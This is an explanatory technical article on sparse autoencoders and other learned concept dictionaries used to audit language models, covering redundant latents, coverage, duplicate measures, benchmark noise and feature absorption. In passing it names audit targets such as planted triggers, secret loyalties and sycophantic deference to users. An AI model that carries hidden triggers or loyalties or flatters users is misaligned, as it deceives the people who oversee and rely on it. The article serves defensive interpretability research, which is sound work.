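# Preventing redundant concepts in learned dictionaries used for model auditing

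## What is a concept dictionary, and what does an audit need from it?

A concept dictionary is a learned set of entries, each meant to stand for one concept. Researchers use it to describe what happens inside a neural network, which computes with long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. The dictionary turns each list into a short description, such as "French text, flattery, a question about tax". Auditors, who examine AI models for hidden or unintended behaviour, use dictionaries to look for problems that a model's answers alone would not reveal.

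The entries often overlap. A dictionary may have dozens of entries for one common concept and none for a rare concept that matters more to the audit. In redundancy collapse, several entries represent the same concept, so the dictionary holds fewer distinct concepts than entries. Researchers have tried to prevent it by rewarding variety during training and by pooling several dictionaries. Whether these methods help an auditor depends on how the entries are produced and what the auditor needs from them.

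### Activations, directions and superposition

When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each of its layers produces a vector of numbers called an activation. In open models of seven to nine billion parameters, this vector typically has about 4,000 numbers, so each activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses about how a network represents concepts in that space. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction, so an activation that extends further along the "French" direction represents French more strongly. A feature is a concept or direction that the model itself uses in this way. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost,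 but not exactly, perpendicular.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through cases small enough to check by hand. In one, two features share a number line, one at +1 and the other at −1. A positive reading means the first feature is present, a negative reading means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme fails only when both occur at once and cancel. If each occurs independently with probability *p*, that happens with probability *p*², which is very small for rare features. Three features fit in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. When only one is active, at strength *t*, the readings along the other two directions are −*t*/2. Setting negative readings to zero removes them, so recovery is exact. But if all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from the case where none is active.

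So superposition works as long as few features are active at once. It means that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features, and that any list with only as many entries as dimensions is too short to include every feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train on the activations of a larger network. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and has two parts: an encoder, which determines when the latent fires and how strongly, and a decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction.

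Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x-b_{pre})+b_{enc}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,z+b_{pre}$$

Here *x* is the activation, *z* lists the strengths of all the latents, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. The matrices *W* and the offsets *b* are what training adjusts. ReLU is the rule that sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the loss

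$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. The penalty favours explanations with few active latents, while the reconstruction term, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), keeps the encoder from producing sparse labels that do not preserve the activation.

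For example, suppose a toy SAE has three latents in two dimensions. Its encoder and decoder both use the directions from the plane example, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and all offsets are zero. For the activation (2, 0.3), the encoder takes the dot product with each direction and gets 2, −0.74 and −1.26. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, so only the first latent fires. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the loss is 0.29.

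The example also shows a flaw in the L1 penalty. If the first latent fired at 1.95 instead of 2, the error would rise to 0.0925 but the penalty would fall to 0.195, lowering the loss to 0.2875. Training therefore pushes the latent slightly below its correct value. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents directly, so they can drop the penalty and train on reconstruction error alone. Two related methods are also common in this literature. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.

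This process uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and proposes a description. Shi and colleagues distinguish "latent" from "feature" because whether a latent matches a feature of the model still has to be established. Sometimes a match is not possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together in the training data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

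Researchers usually describe a trained SAE with a few numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reconstructs, for which *Beyond SAEs* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_n\lVert x_n-\hat{x}_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n\lVert x_n-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where *x̄* is the mean activation. A dictionary that always guessed the mean would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1.

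A third measure is the number of dead latents, those that have stopped firing. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance. But about 2, 35 and 65 percent of the latents, respectively, never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents died without countermeasures. They cut the share to 7 percent in an SAE with 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. A dictionary's nominal size is therefore only an upper limit on the number of concepts in it. Duplicates lower the true number further, and they are harder to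 notice than dead latents because they do fire.

### Prototypes and named concepts

An SAE is attached to a finished model and describes it from the outside. Two other kinds of dictionary are part of the model itself and affect its decisions.

A prototype is a learned reference point against which a classifier compares its inputs. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, an image classifier that *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) uses to introduce the family. ProtoPNet converts a picture into a grid of vectors, one for each region. It then compares every prototype with every region and keeps each prototype's highest similarity score. A final layer multiplies those scores by positive weights and adds them up for each class. The explanation has the form "this looks like that", for example "this bird is a cardinal because its head looks like that head". To make the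 prototypes viewable, training periodically replaces each one with the nearest patch from a training image. Early designs gave every class a fixed number of prototypes, and Elhadri and colleagues note that this produced many redundant ones.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of human-understandable concepts that were named in advance, such as wing colour or beak shape, and then predicts the answer from them. The list of concepts comes from expert annotators or from a language model that has seen only the class names. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) object in *Caption Bottleneck Models* that a static list like this restricts discovery. The model's attraction is that a user can correct the concepts it predicts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates a user who replaces wrongly predicted concepts with the true values, and with its training method the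 model's accuracy rises with each group of concepts corrected.

A missing concept affects the three kinds of dictionary differently. If an SAE lacks a concept, the audited model still uses it, but the auditor doesn't see it. A prototype classifier can base its decisions only on similarities to the prototypes it has. A concept bottleneck should be just as strict, but in practice the model leaks extra information through the values of the concepts it does have. According to work cited in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), one likely cause is a bottleneck too small for the information the model needs to pass through it. The value an auditor reads as "wing colour" may therefore also encode unnamed information.

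### What an auditor does with the entries

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Its examples include a model that defers sycophantically to users and one with a secret geopolitical loyalty. An auditor can talk to the model, and a dictionary gives them other options.

The most direct way to use a dictionary in an audit is to read the top latents. Sheshadri and colleagues give an automated investigator, itself a language model, the 50 strongest latents at each token position for 50 generic prompts, after filtering out positions where the latents share no common theme. The auditor doesn't need to suspect anything in particular beforehand. But each list has only 50 places, and if 12 go to variants of one concept, 11 of those tell the auditor little new.

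An auditor with a specific suspicion can instead search the dictionary for a latent that matches it. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks about concepts they expected a good dictionary to contain, such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a simple predictor to each latent and recorded the best score. An auditor can do the same with labelled examples of, say, flattery. A match shows only that the model represents the concept. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet but warned against reading much into this, because a model that knows about lying does not necessarily lie.

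An auditor tests whether a latent affects behaviour by intervening on it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) describes the two standard interventions. Ablation subtracts the latent's contribution from the activation, and steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction. A result is convincing if the suspect behaviour changes and unrelated behaviour does not. Wu and Che treat automatic descriptions of latents as hypotheses until they pass such tests.

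Dictionaries also allow comparisons between models. Wu and Che train one dictionary jointly on four language models, then attach a new model by fitting only a new decoder. The dictionary fits new models less well, leaving 59 percent of the variance unexplained for Mistral and 73 percent for Qwen when each was added this way, compared with 31 to 53 percent for the models it was trained on. Wu and Che then train a second dictionary on the unexplained remainder, where they expect to find whatever is specific to the new model.

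### Coverage and reconstruction

All of these uses need an entry for the concept in question. Audit coverage is the share of the concepts relevant to an audit that at least one entry represents well enough for the auditor to find. For a dictionary *D* and a list *C* of relevant concepts,

$$\mathrm{coverage}(D)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{j\in D}\,s(j,c)\ge\tau\Big]$$

where *s*(*j*, *c*) scores how well entry *j* tracks concept *c*, for instance on labelled text, and τ is the score at which an auditor would notice. The bracket counts 1 if the best entry reaches the threshold and 0 if none does. A second entry for the same concept adds nothing.

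Explained variance can barely change when a dictionary lacks an entry that an audit needs. Suppose a model has a planted trigger that occurs on one token in 10,000, and that on those tokens it adds a component with a quarter of the variance of a typical activation. If no other entry can reconstruct that component, omitting the trigger's entry lowers the share of variance explained by 0.25/10,000. A dictionary that explained 90 percent with the entry would explain 89.9975 percent without it. An auditor would not notice the difference between these scores, even though only the dictionary with the entry supports the audit. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that activates one latent at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading latents throughout the space, but it would have no structure useful for interpretation.

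The gap is large in practice. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. When some directions occurred far more often than others, the SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The same review describes an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who trained SAEs on a model that had learned chess from game transcripts. The best SAE scored 0.48 for coverage of board properties. Linear probes, which are predictors trained on labelled examples of each property, scored 0.98 on the same activations, so the SAEs missed much of the information about the board that the activations contained.

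Rare concepts seem to be missing most often. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that when an SAE with a fixed number of latents is trained on broad data, the latents go to the most common patterns. It cites Templeton and colleagues, who confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough but found latents for only about 60 percent of them in their largest SAE. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar failure with bird images, where none of the four pictures retrieved for the concept "purple underparts" showed it. The reconstruction may still contain the information when an entry is missing, because several broader latents can specify a concept jointly, but an auditor who reads entries one at a time would miss the concept.

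An auditor who can already name a concept and label examples of it can train a probe, which works better than a dictionary, judging by the chess evidence. Dictionaries are useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to include in the list *C*. Nobody can directly compute coverage of those concepts, so any measured value is an estimate based on the concepts that were listed.

If 300 of a dictionary's 1,000 entries duplicate others, removing the duplicates frees room for up to 300 more concepts. But the freed entries may not go to concepts an auditor needs, and some might become directions that are unlike the rest and mean nothing. A rule that pushes entries apart might also merge concepts that lie close together, such as praise and flattery, when the audit depends on the difference. And what looks like duplication in an SAE may be feature splitting, where several narrower latents divide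 one broad concept, or a side effect of feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific one has taken over. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) scores the distinctiveness and comprehensiveness of prototypes separately, which allows for a dictionary to gain one without the other. It remains an open question whether making the entries more varied raises coverage or only changes which concepts are covered.

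## How is redundancy measured, and which measures can be trusted?

Whether one dictionary is less redundant than another depends on what counts as a duplicate. Researchers use at least four criteria, and the same two latents can be duplicates under one criterion but not another.

The strictest criterion is exact duplication. Two latents with identical encoders and decoder directions fire on the same inputs and add the same vector, so deleting one and doubling the strength of the other leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Trained latents rarely match this closely, so many studies instead use cosine similarity to find near-parallel decoder directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers can also compare the inputs on which two latents fire, or the latents' written explanations.

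The cosine similarity of two latents' decoder directions and the overlap in their firing can give opposite results. A common score for overlap in firing is the Jaccard index, the number of inputs on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Suppose latents A and B both have the decoder direction (1, 0). Over ten tokens, A fires only on tokens 1 to 3, which are French words in a contract, and B fires only on tokens 4 to 6, which are French words in a chat message. Their cosine is 1, but their Jaccard index is 0/6 = 0. Latents C and D have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both fire only on tokens 1 to 3. Their cosine is 0, but their Jaccard index is 3/3 = 1.

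Which pair is redundant depends on what the auditor is doing. If the auditor lists the strongest latents at each token, C and D are redundant because they take up two places in the list for token 2, whereas A and B never appear in the same list. If the auditor steers the model with the latents, A and B are redundant because using both would repeat the same experiment, while C and D would give two different ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) favours comparing decoder directions. It treats a latent's decoder direction as what a unit represents and its activation as how much of that unit is present, so by its definition A and B are redundant and C and D are not.

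Shared explanations are weaker evidence than either. Explanations usually come from a latent's strongest examples, so two latents that differ only on weaker examples can share an explanation. Overlap in firing can also be ambiguous. In a hierarchy of latents for the image model CLIP, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found about 1,700 latents whose Jaccard index with their closest sibling was above 0.5. For DINO, another image model, there were about 700. Most were low in the hierarchy, where latents are increasingly alike and it is hard to tell automatically whether they are redundant or just very similar.

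Whether two latents count as duplicates can depend on whether their cosine similarity is signed or absolute. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes pairs of latents whose encoders and decoders both point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation is never negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both ends of one axis. The cosine similarity of such a pair is close to -1, which would count as very different on a signed measure but as a duplicate on an absolute one.

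### The measures on a small example

Suppose a model has four features in three dimensions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.71, 0.71). Dictionary P has latents for the first three, but its fourth latent is (0.96, 0.28, 0), which is nearly a copy of the first. An auditor should prefer dictionary Q, which has one latent for each of the four features.

The most common measure is nearest-neighbour cosine. For *L* latents with unit-length decoder directions *d*, its average is

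$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\max_{j\neq i} d_i^{\top}d_j$$

In P, the nearest-neighbour cosines are 0.96, 0.96, 0.28 and 0, which average 0.55. In Q they are 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.71, which average 0.53. The average barely distinguishes P from Q because Q's fourth feature lies close to two others. Some studies therefore count only high values. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) reports the share of latents whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.9, which is 50 percent for P and 0 percent for Q.

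A related measure is the share of entries left after deduplication, which groups similar latents and keeps one from each group. At a threshold of 0.9, P keeps three of its four latents and Q keeps all four. At 0.7, both keep three. Because the result depends on the threshold, *Beyond SAEs* objects to using only one and repeats the count at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It also requires every pair within a group to pass the threshold. Without that rule, Q's fourth latent would link (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) into one group, although they are perpendicular.

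Two other measures describe how widely the whole dictionary spreads. Effective rank estimates the number of directions that the dictionary uses substantially. It starts from the singular values σ, which measure the dictionary's extent along each of its main axes:

$$\mathrm{erank}(D)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k\sigma_k}$$

P's singular values are 1.41, 1 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 2.96 out of a possible 3. Log-determinant volume is based on the volume of a box whose edges are the dictionary's directions. For two unit vectors with cosine *c*, the determinant of their table of cosines is 1 − *c*², the squared area of the parallelogram they span. The determinant is 1 for a perpendicular pair (logarithm 0) and 0.08 for P's near-duplicates (logarithm −2.55). If a dictionary has more entries than dimensions, the determinant of its full table is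 always zero, so researchers can add the identity matrix first and compute log det(*I* + *DD*ᵀ), where the rows of *D* are the decoder directions. For P this is log 12, or 2.48.

The remaining measures need a reference bank, a list of features that the dictionary ought to contain. Coverage can then use cosine as its score, with a threshold of, say, 0.8. Uniqueness, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, compute from known features, assigns each latent to its closest feature and counts how many different features appear:

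$$\mathrm{uniqueness}=\frac{\big|\{i^*(j):j=1,\dots,L\}\big|}{L},\qquad i^*(j)=\arg\max_i\,|d_j^{\top}f_i|$$

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one to maximize the total absolute cosine similarity, then averages that similarity over the pairs.

| Measure | Dictionary P (near-duplicate) | Dictionary Q (all four features) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | 0.55 | 0.53 |
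| Left after deduplication at 0.9 | 75% | 100% |
| Left after deduplication at 0.7 | 75% | 75% |
| Effective rank | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| log det(*I* + *DD*ᵀ) | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Coverage at 0.8 | 75% | 100% |
| Uniqueness | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Matching score (MCC) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The effective ranks are identical because three perpendicular latents already span the space, so adding any fourth unit vector, even an exact copy of the first, produces the same singular values. Volume measures can miss duplicates for the same reason. This matters for SAEs because they have far more latents than dimensions. An SAE with 65,000 latents trained on activations with 2,304 dimensions cannot have an effective rank above 2,304, however many distinct concepts it holds.

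Nearest-neighbour measures detect duplicate latents, but two latents can also have a high cosine because each mixes the same correlated features. Suppose two perpendicular features often occur together, and the SAE learns one latent along (1, 0.5) and another along (0.5, 1). Their cosine is 0.8, yet each mostly tracks a different feature, so deleting either would lose information. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) studied this mixing in toy models and found that the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents was lowest when L0 matched the true number of active features, and rose when L0 was too low or too high. A new training method that lowers the average cosine may therefore have reduced mixing without removing any duplicates.

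Most of these scores also give every latent the same weight. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten most frequently firing latents supplied a median of 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input, and over 30 percent in some SAEs. The latents that contributed most were also more redundant and harder to interpret than the rest. A dictionary in which 1 percent of latents are duplicates may therefore look much more repetitive than that to someone reading its output. Pan, Wang and Lei propose in *Beyond Sparsity* to score the variety of both the whole dictionary and the few latents selected as an explanation.

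### Testing against known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate artificial activations from a list they control. Their standard test model has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. To produce an activation, a program decides which features are present, draws a strength for each one, and adds their directions together. Each activation contains about 34 features.

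The model includes several complications found in real data. A few features are common and most are rare, with probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005. Some tend to occur together. A further 10,880 features form 128 family trees, in which a child can be present only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be present at once. For example, "golden retriever" and "poodle" would be two children of "dog". The directions also overlap slightly, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.15 between a feature and its nearest neighbour, roughly the value for random directions at this size. A cosine of 0.9 between two latents is therefore far higher than chance would produce.

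Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, because they expect SAEs for real models to have fewer latents than the model has features. They compared five architectures: standard L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation from its first 128 latents alone, from its first 512 alone, and so on, which encourages general concepts to come first. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained.

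F1 measures whether a latent fires at the right times. It combines precision, the share of a latent's firings on which its matched feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The results page of Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* gives these averages over five seeds at an L0 of 25:

| Architecture | Explained variance | Uniqueness | MCC | F1 |
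|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.828 | 0.693 | 0.446 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.732 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.984 | 0.757 | 0.732 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.999 | 0.793 | 0.879 |
| Standard L1 | 0.765 | 0.898 | 0.604 | 0.556 |

Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but the lowest uniqueness and F1. It also had no dead latents in any setting, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction and dead latents would have chosen it. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions make the feature directions overlap more. As overlap increased, reconstruction got worse for the other architectures but improved for Matching Pursuit, even as its MCC and F1 fell. Its more flexible way of choosing latents apparently let it use accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activation without learning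 the features behind it.

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) computed coherence, the largest cosine between any two entries, for SAEs on image and text models. Matching Pursuit scored much higher than the other architectures, which all seem to have a built-in tendency against learning nearly identical latents. The high score was a useful warning here, but coherence depends on a single pair, so it does not show how many duplicates there are.

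Uniqueness can also mislead, because it sets no minimum for how close a latent must be to its matched feature. If each of 4,096 latents were matched to one of the 16,384 features at random, about 88 percent of the matches would be distinct. Matching Pursuit's 0.828 is below that level, and standard L1's 0.898 is barely above it. Uniqueness also doesn't rise reliably with quality. When the L0 fell from 25 to 20, BatchTopK's F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.82, but its uniqueness fell from 0.984 to 0.976.

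Neither uniqueness nor MCC accounts for features that have no latent. A dictionary that perfectly matched 4,096 of the 16,384 features would score 1.0 on both while covering only 25 percent of the full list. By the same arithmetic, BatchTopK's latents match about 4,030 different features (24.6 percent) and Matching Pursuit's about 3,390 (20.7 percent). These are upper limits because some of the matches are poor. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

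The benchmark is a favourable case in that every feature really is a direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that they do not know how much correlation or hierarchy there is among a real model's features, or what else their simulation leaves out.

### Random directions as a baseline

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the experiment in which SAEs reconstructed artificial activations well but missed most of the 3,200 features behind them. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. In an easier version where all the features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's better recovery to its fixed limit on the number of active latents per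 input, which leaves fewer other ways to reconstruct the data during training. With common and rare features mixed, TopK recovered 43 percent, far more than the other three architectures.

The ranking of architectures is not settled. When Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the 16,384-feature benchmark, Matryoshka came last of four, with an average best cosine of 0.31 between true and learned features, and TopK came first with 0.64. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best. The two groups used different training settings and scores, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to choose an architecture based on one synthetic test.

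Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores can be used to distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one on real models, where the true features are unknown. They trained SAEs on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three partly random versions. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, one kept its encoder fixed, and a "soft-frozen" one kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If a model's features are unrelated to those starting points, the chance that any of the 73,728 latents on Gemma could reach a given feature is below one in 10³¹⁵.

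The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE still explained 79 percent of the variance on Gemma, against 85 percent for the fully trained one. The automatic explanations of its latents were nearly as accurate, at 0.88 against 0.90. It scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tries to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. On labelled concepts such as sentiment and profession, its best single latent reached 66 percent accuracy, against 72 percent for the fully trained SAE and 69 percent for one with a fully frozen random decoder. With tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with almost any common concept by chance.

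Full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons with frozen versions, better concept detection in 21 and better editing in 20. But the gaps are small enough that a good absolute score is poor evidence of learned features, so the margin over a random baseline is what matters.

The same baseline exposes a weakness in the geometric measures. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a frozen random decoder would have essentially no pairs above 0.9, would lose nothing to deduplication, and would have an effective rank near the maximum. It would score very well on every measure of variety even though none of its directions were learned.

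### Noise and errors in the benchmarks

Most researchers who propose a new kind of SAE evaluate it with SAEBench, a standard set of tests on real language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of SAEBench's quality measures. None of them counts duplicates, but researchers use them to argue that a change to the dictionary was worthwhile.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE. The most stable was sae-probes, which trains simple classifiers on one or a few latents for 113 labelled tasks. With a single latent per task, a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs is meaningful. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether the other classes are unaffected. When it removes 50 latents, its average score is 0.094, and two SAEs must differ by 0.083 for the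 difference to be meaningful.

He then tracked scores during training on TPP and a related test, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). SCR trains a classifier on data in which two attributes always occur together, such as profession and gender, and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears when the latents for the unwanted attribute are removed. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that a less trained SAE is better.

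Chanin built versions of three kinds of test for the synthetic benchmark, where he could compare their scores with the truth. Across 35 trained SAEs, the accuracy of the best single latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with MCC. At their usual settings, TPP had a correlation of −0.03 and SCR had one of 0.65. But SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. He recommends against using TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs.

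He also shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but received another latent's direction. The accuracy of sae-probes stayed at 0.881 and the explanation score at 0.790, because those tests use only the encoder. A causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Shuffling would not affect decoder cosines, effective rank or volume either, since the set of directions is unchanged. A dictionary can therefore pass both the detection tests and the variety tests while its latents add the wrong directions, and only an intervention would reveal the fault.

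Small improvements are hard to detect even with the better tests. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores differed between the variants by more than chance would explain. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two were versions of sae-probes, and one was a causal editing score. Adding a diversity penalty to an existing SAE may well make a similarly small difference, so a gain reported from one seed on one of the noisier tests is almost no evidence of a real improvement.

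### What counts as evidence about coverage

Only measures that compare latents with a reference bank of known features or concepts measure coverage directly. On synthetic data the bank can be complete, so the right score is the share of all true features that some latent recovers, and uniqueness is a separate check for wasted latents. On a real model, the nearest equivalent is the accuracy of the best single latent on each of many labelled concepts, reported as a gain over a random baseline and averaged over several seeds. A classifier that combines 16 latents doesn't measure how well a single latent captures a concept, which matters because an auditor usually reads latents one at a time. In Chanin's synthetic tests, 16-latent classifiers were also above 99 percent accurate for almost every SAE, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

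Nearest-neighbour cosine and deduplication can locate latents worth inspecting, and overlap in firing can help separate copies from mixtures, but none of these measures shows which concepts are missing. Effective rank and volume describe only how the directions are spread out. Matching latents between seeds tests reproducibility, but a dictionary could reproduce the same duplicates every time. Zhang and Wang list non-redundancy and completeness as separate requirements, which fits this evidence. However, they measure completeness by reconstruction, and the synthetic experiments show how far that measure can be from true completeness.

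SAEBench's original concept-detection test uses labelled concepts such as language, profession and news topic. These are common in ordinary text, and SAEs recover common features best, so a high score is weak evidence that a dictionary has a latent for a rare trigger or a hidden loyalty.

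## Why do sparse autoencoders spend several latents on one concept?

An SAE's training loss doesn't measure how many distinct concepts the dictionary represents, so a dictionary that uses several latents for one concept can have a lower loss than a dictionary with one latent per concept. This can happen in several ways, which the cosine similarity between two latents doesn't distinguish.

### Copies that cost nothing

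Exact copies of a latent can leave the loss unchanged. Suppose a latent should fire at strength 2. If two identical latents each fire at strength 1 instead, the reconstruction is the same, and so is the L1 penalty, because 1 + 1 = 2. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained an SAE on the image classifier Inception-v1 and found that a meaningful fraction of its 7,680 latents had a nearest neighbour with very high cosine similarity. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, they suggest this kind of duplication as a possible explanation. In a TopK SAE, the two copies would take up two of the *k* places, leaving one fewer for other latents. Copies that fire on different inputs, like the two French latents in the earlier example, avoid this problem.

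SAEs for language models seem to contain fewer near-exact copies. Michaud and colleagues looked at Gemma Scope, a set of open SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Nearest-neighbour cosines were well above the level for random directions, but few were extremely high. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97. In the one SAE they investigated, the neighbour was always dead, meaning it had not fired once in 250 million tokens. Near-exact copies therefore don't explain most of the overlap in these dictionaries.

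### Splitting and absorption

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, give an example of feature splitting. An SAE with 768 latents for GPT-2 had a single weekday latent, while one with 49,152 latents had separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. Splitting need not harm an audit. The split latents take up more places in a list, but an auditor can still read each one and see that they belong together.

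Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) explains it with the concept "starts with S" and the word "short". If "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "short" is the direction (0, 1), then the word "sun" has the activation (1, 0), while "short" has (1, 1) because it also starts with S.

An auditor would want a dictionary with one latent for each direction. With that dictionary, both latents fire at strength 1 on "short", so the L1 penalty is 2λ. If the second latent's decoder direction is instead (0.71, 0.71), which combines both concepts, that latent fires alone on "short" at strength 1.41 and still reconstructs (1, 1) exactly. The penalty on "short" falls to 1.41λ, and nothing changes on "sun".

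A small change to the encoder is enough to produce this pattern. If the first latent's encoder direction is (1, −1), the latent gives 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". An auditor who reads its strongest examples will see only words starting with S and probably label it "starts with S", even though it doesn't activate on "short". A latent for deception could similarly fail to activate on some instances of deception, and these might be the ones the auditor most needs to see.

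Absorption also repeats one concept across many latents. If 50 common words starting with S each had a latent like the one for "short", the direction for "starts with S" would be part of all 50 decoder directions, as well as the general latent's. Any two of the word latents would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each would have a similarity of 0.71 with the general latent. Deduplication at a threshold of 0.9 would remove none of them.

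Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a toy model with four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently. When the researchers made one feature fire only if another did, the SAE showed absorption in that pair but still recovered the other two.

They then looked for it in real SAEs, using first letters because the right answer is always known. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its cosine with the direction a linear probe found for "starts with S" was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed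 the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

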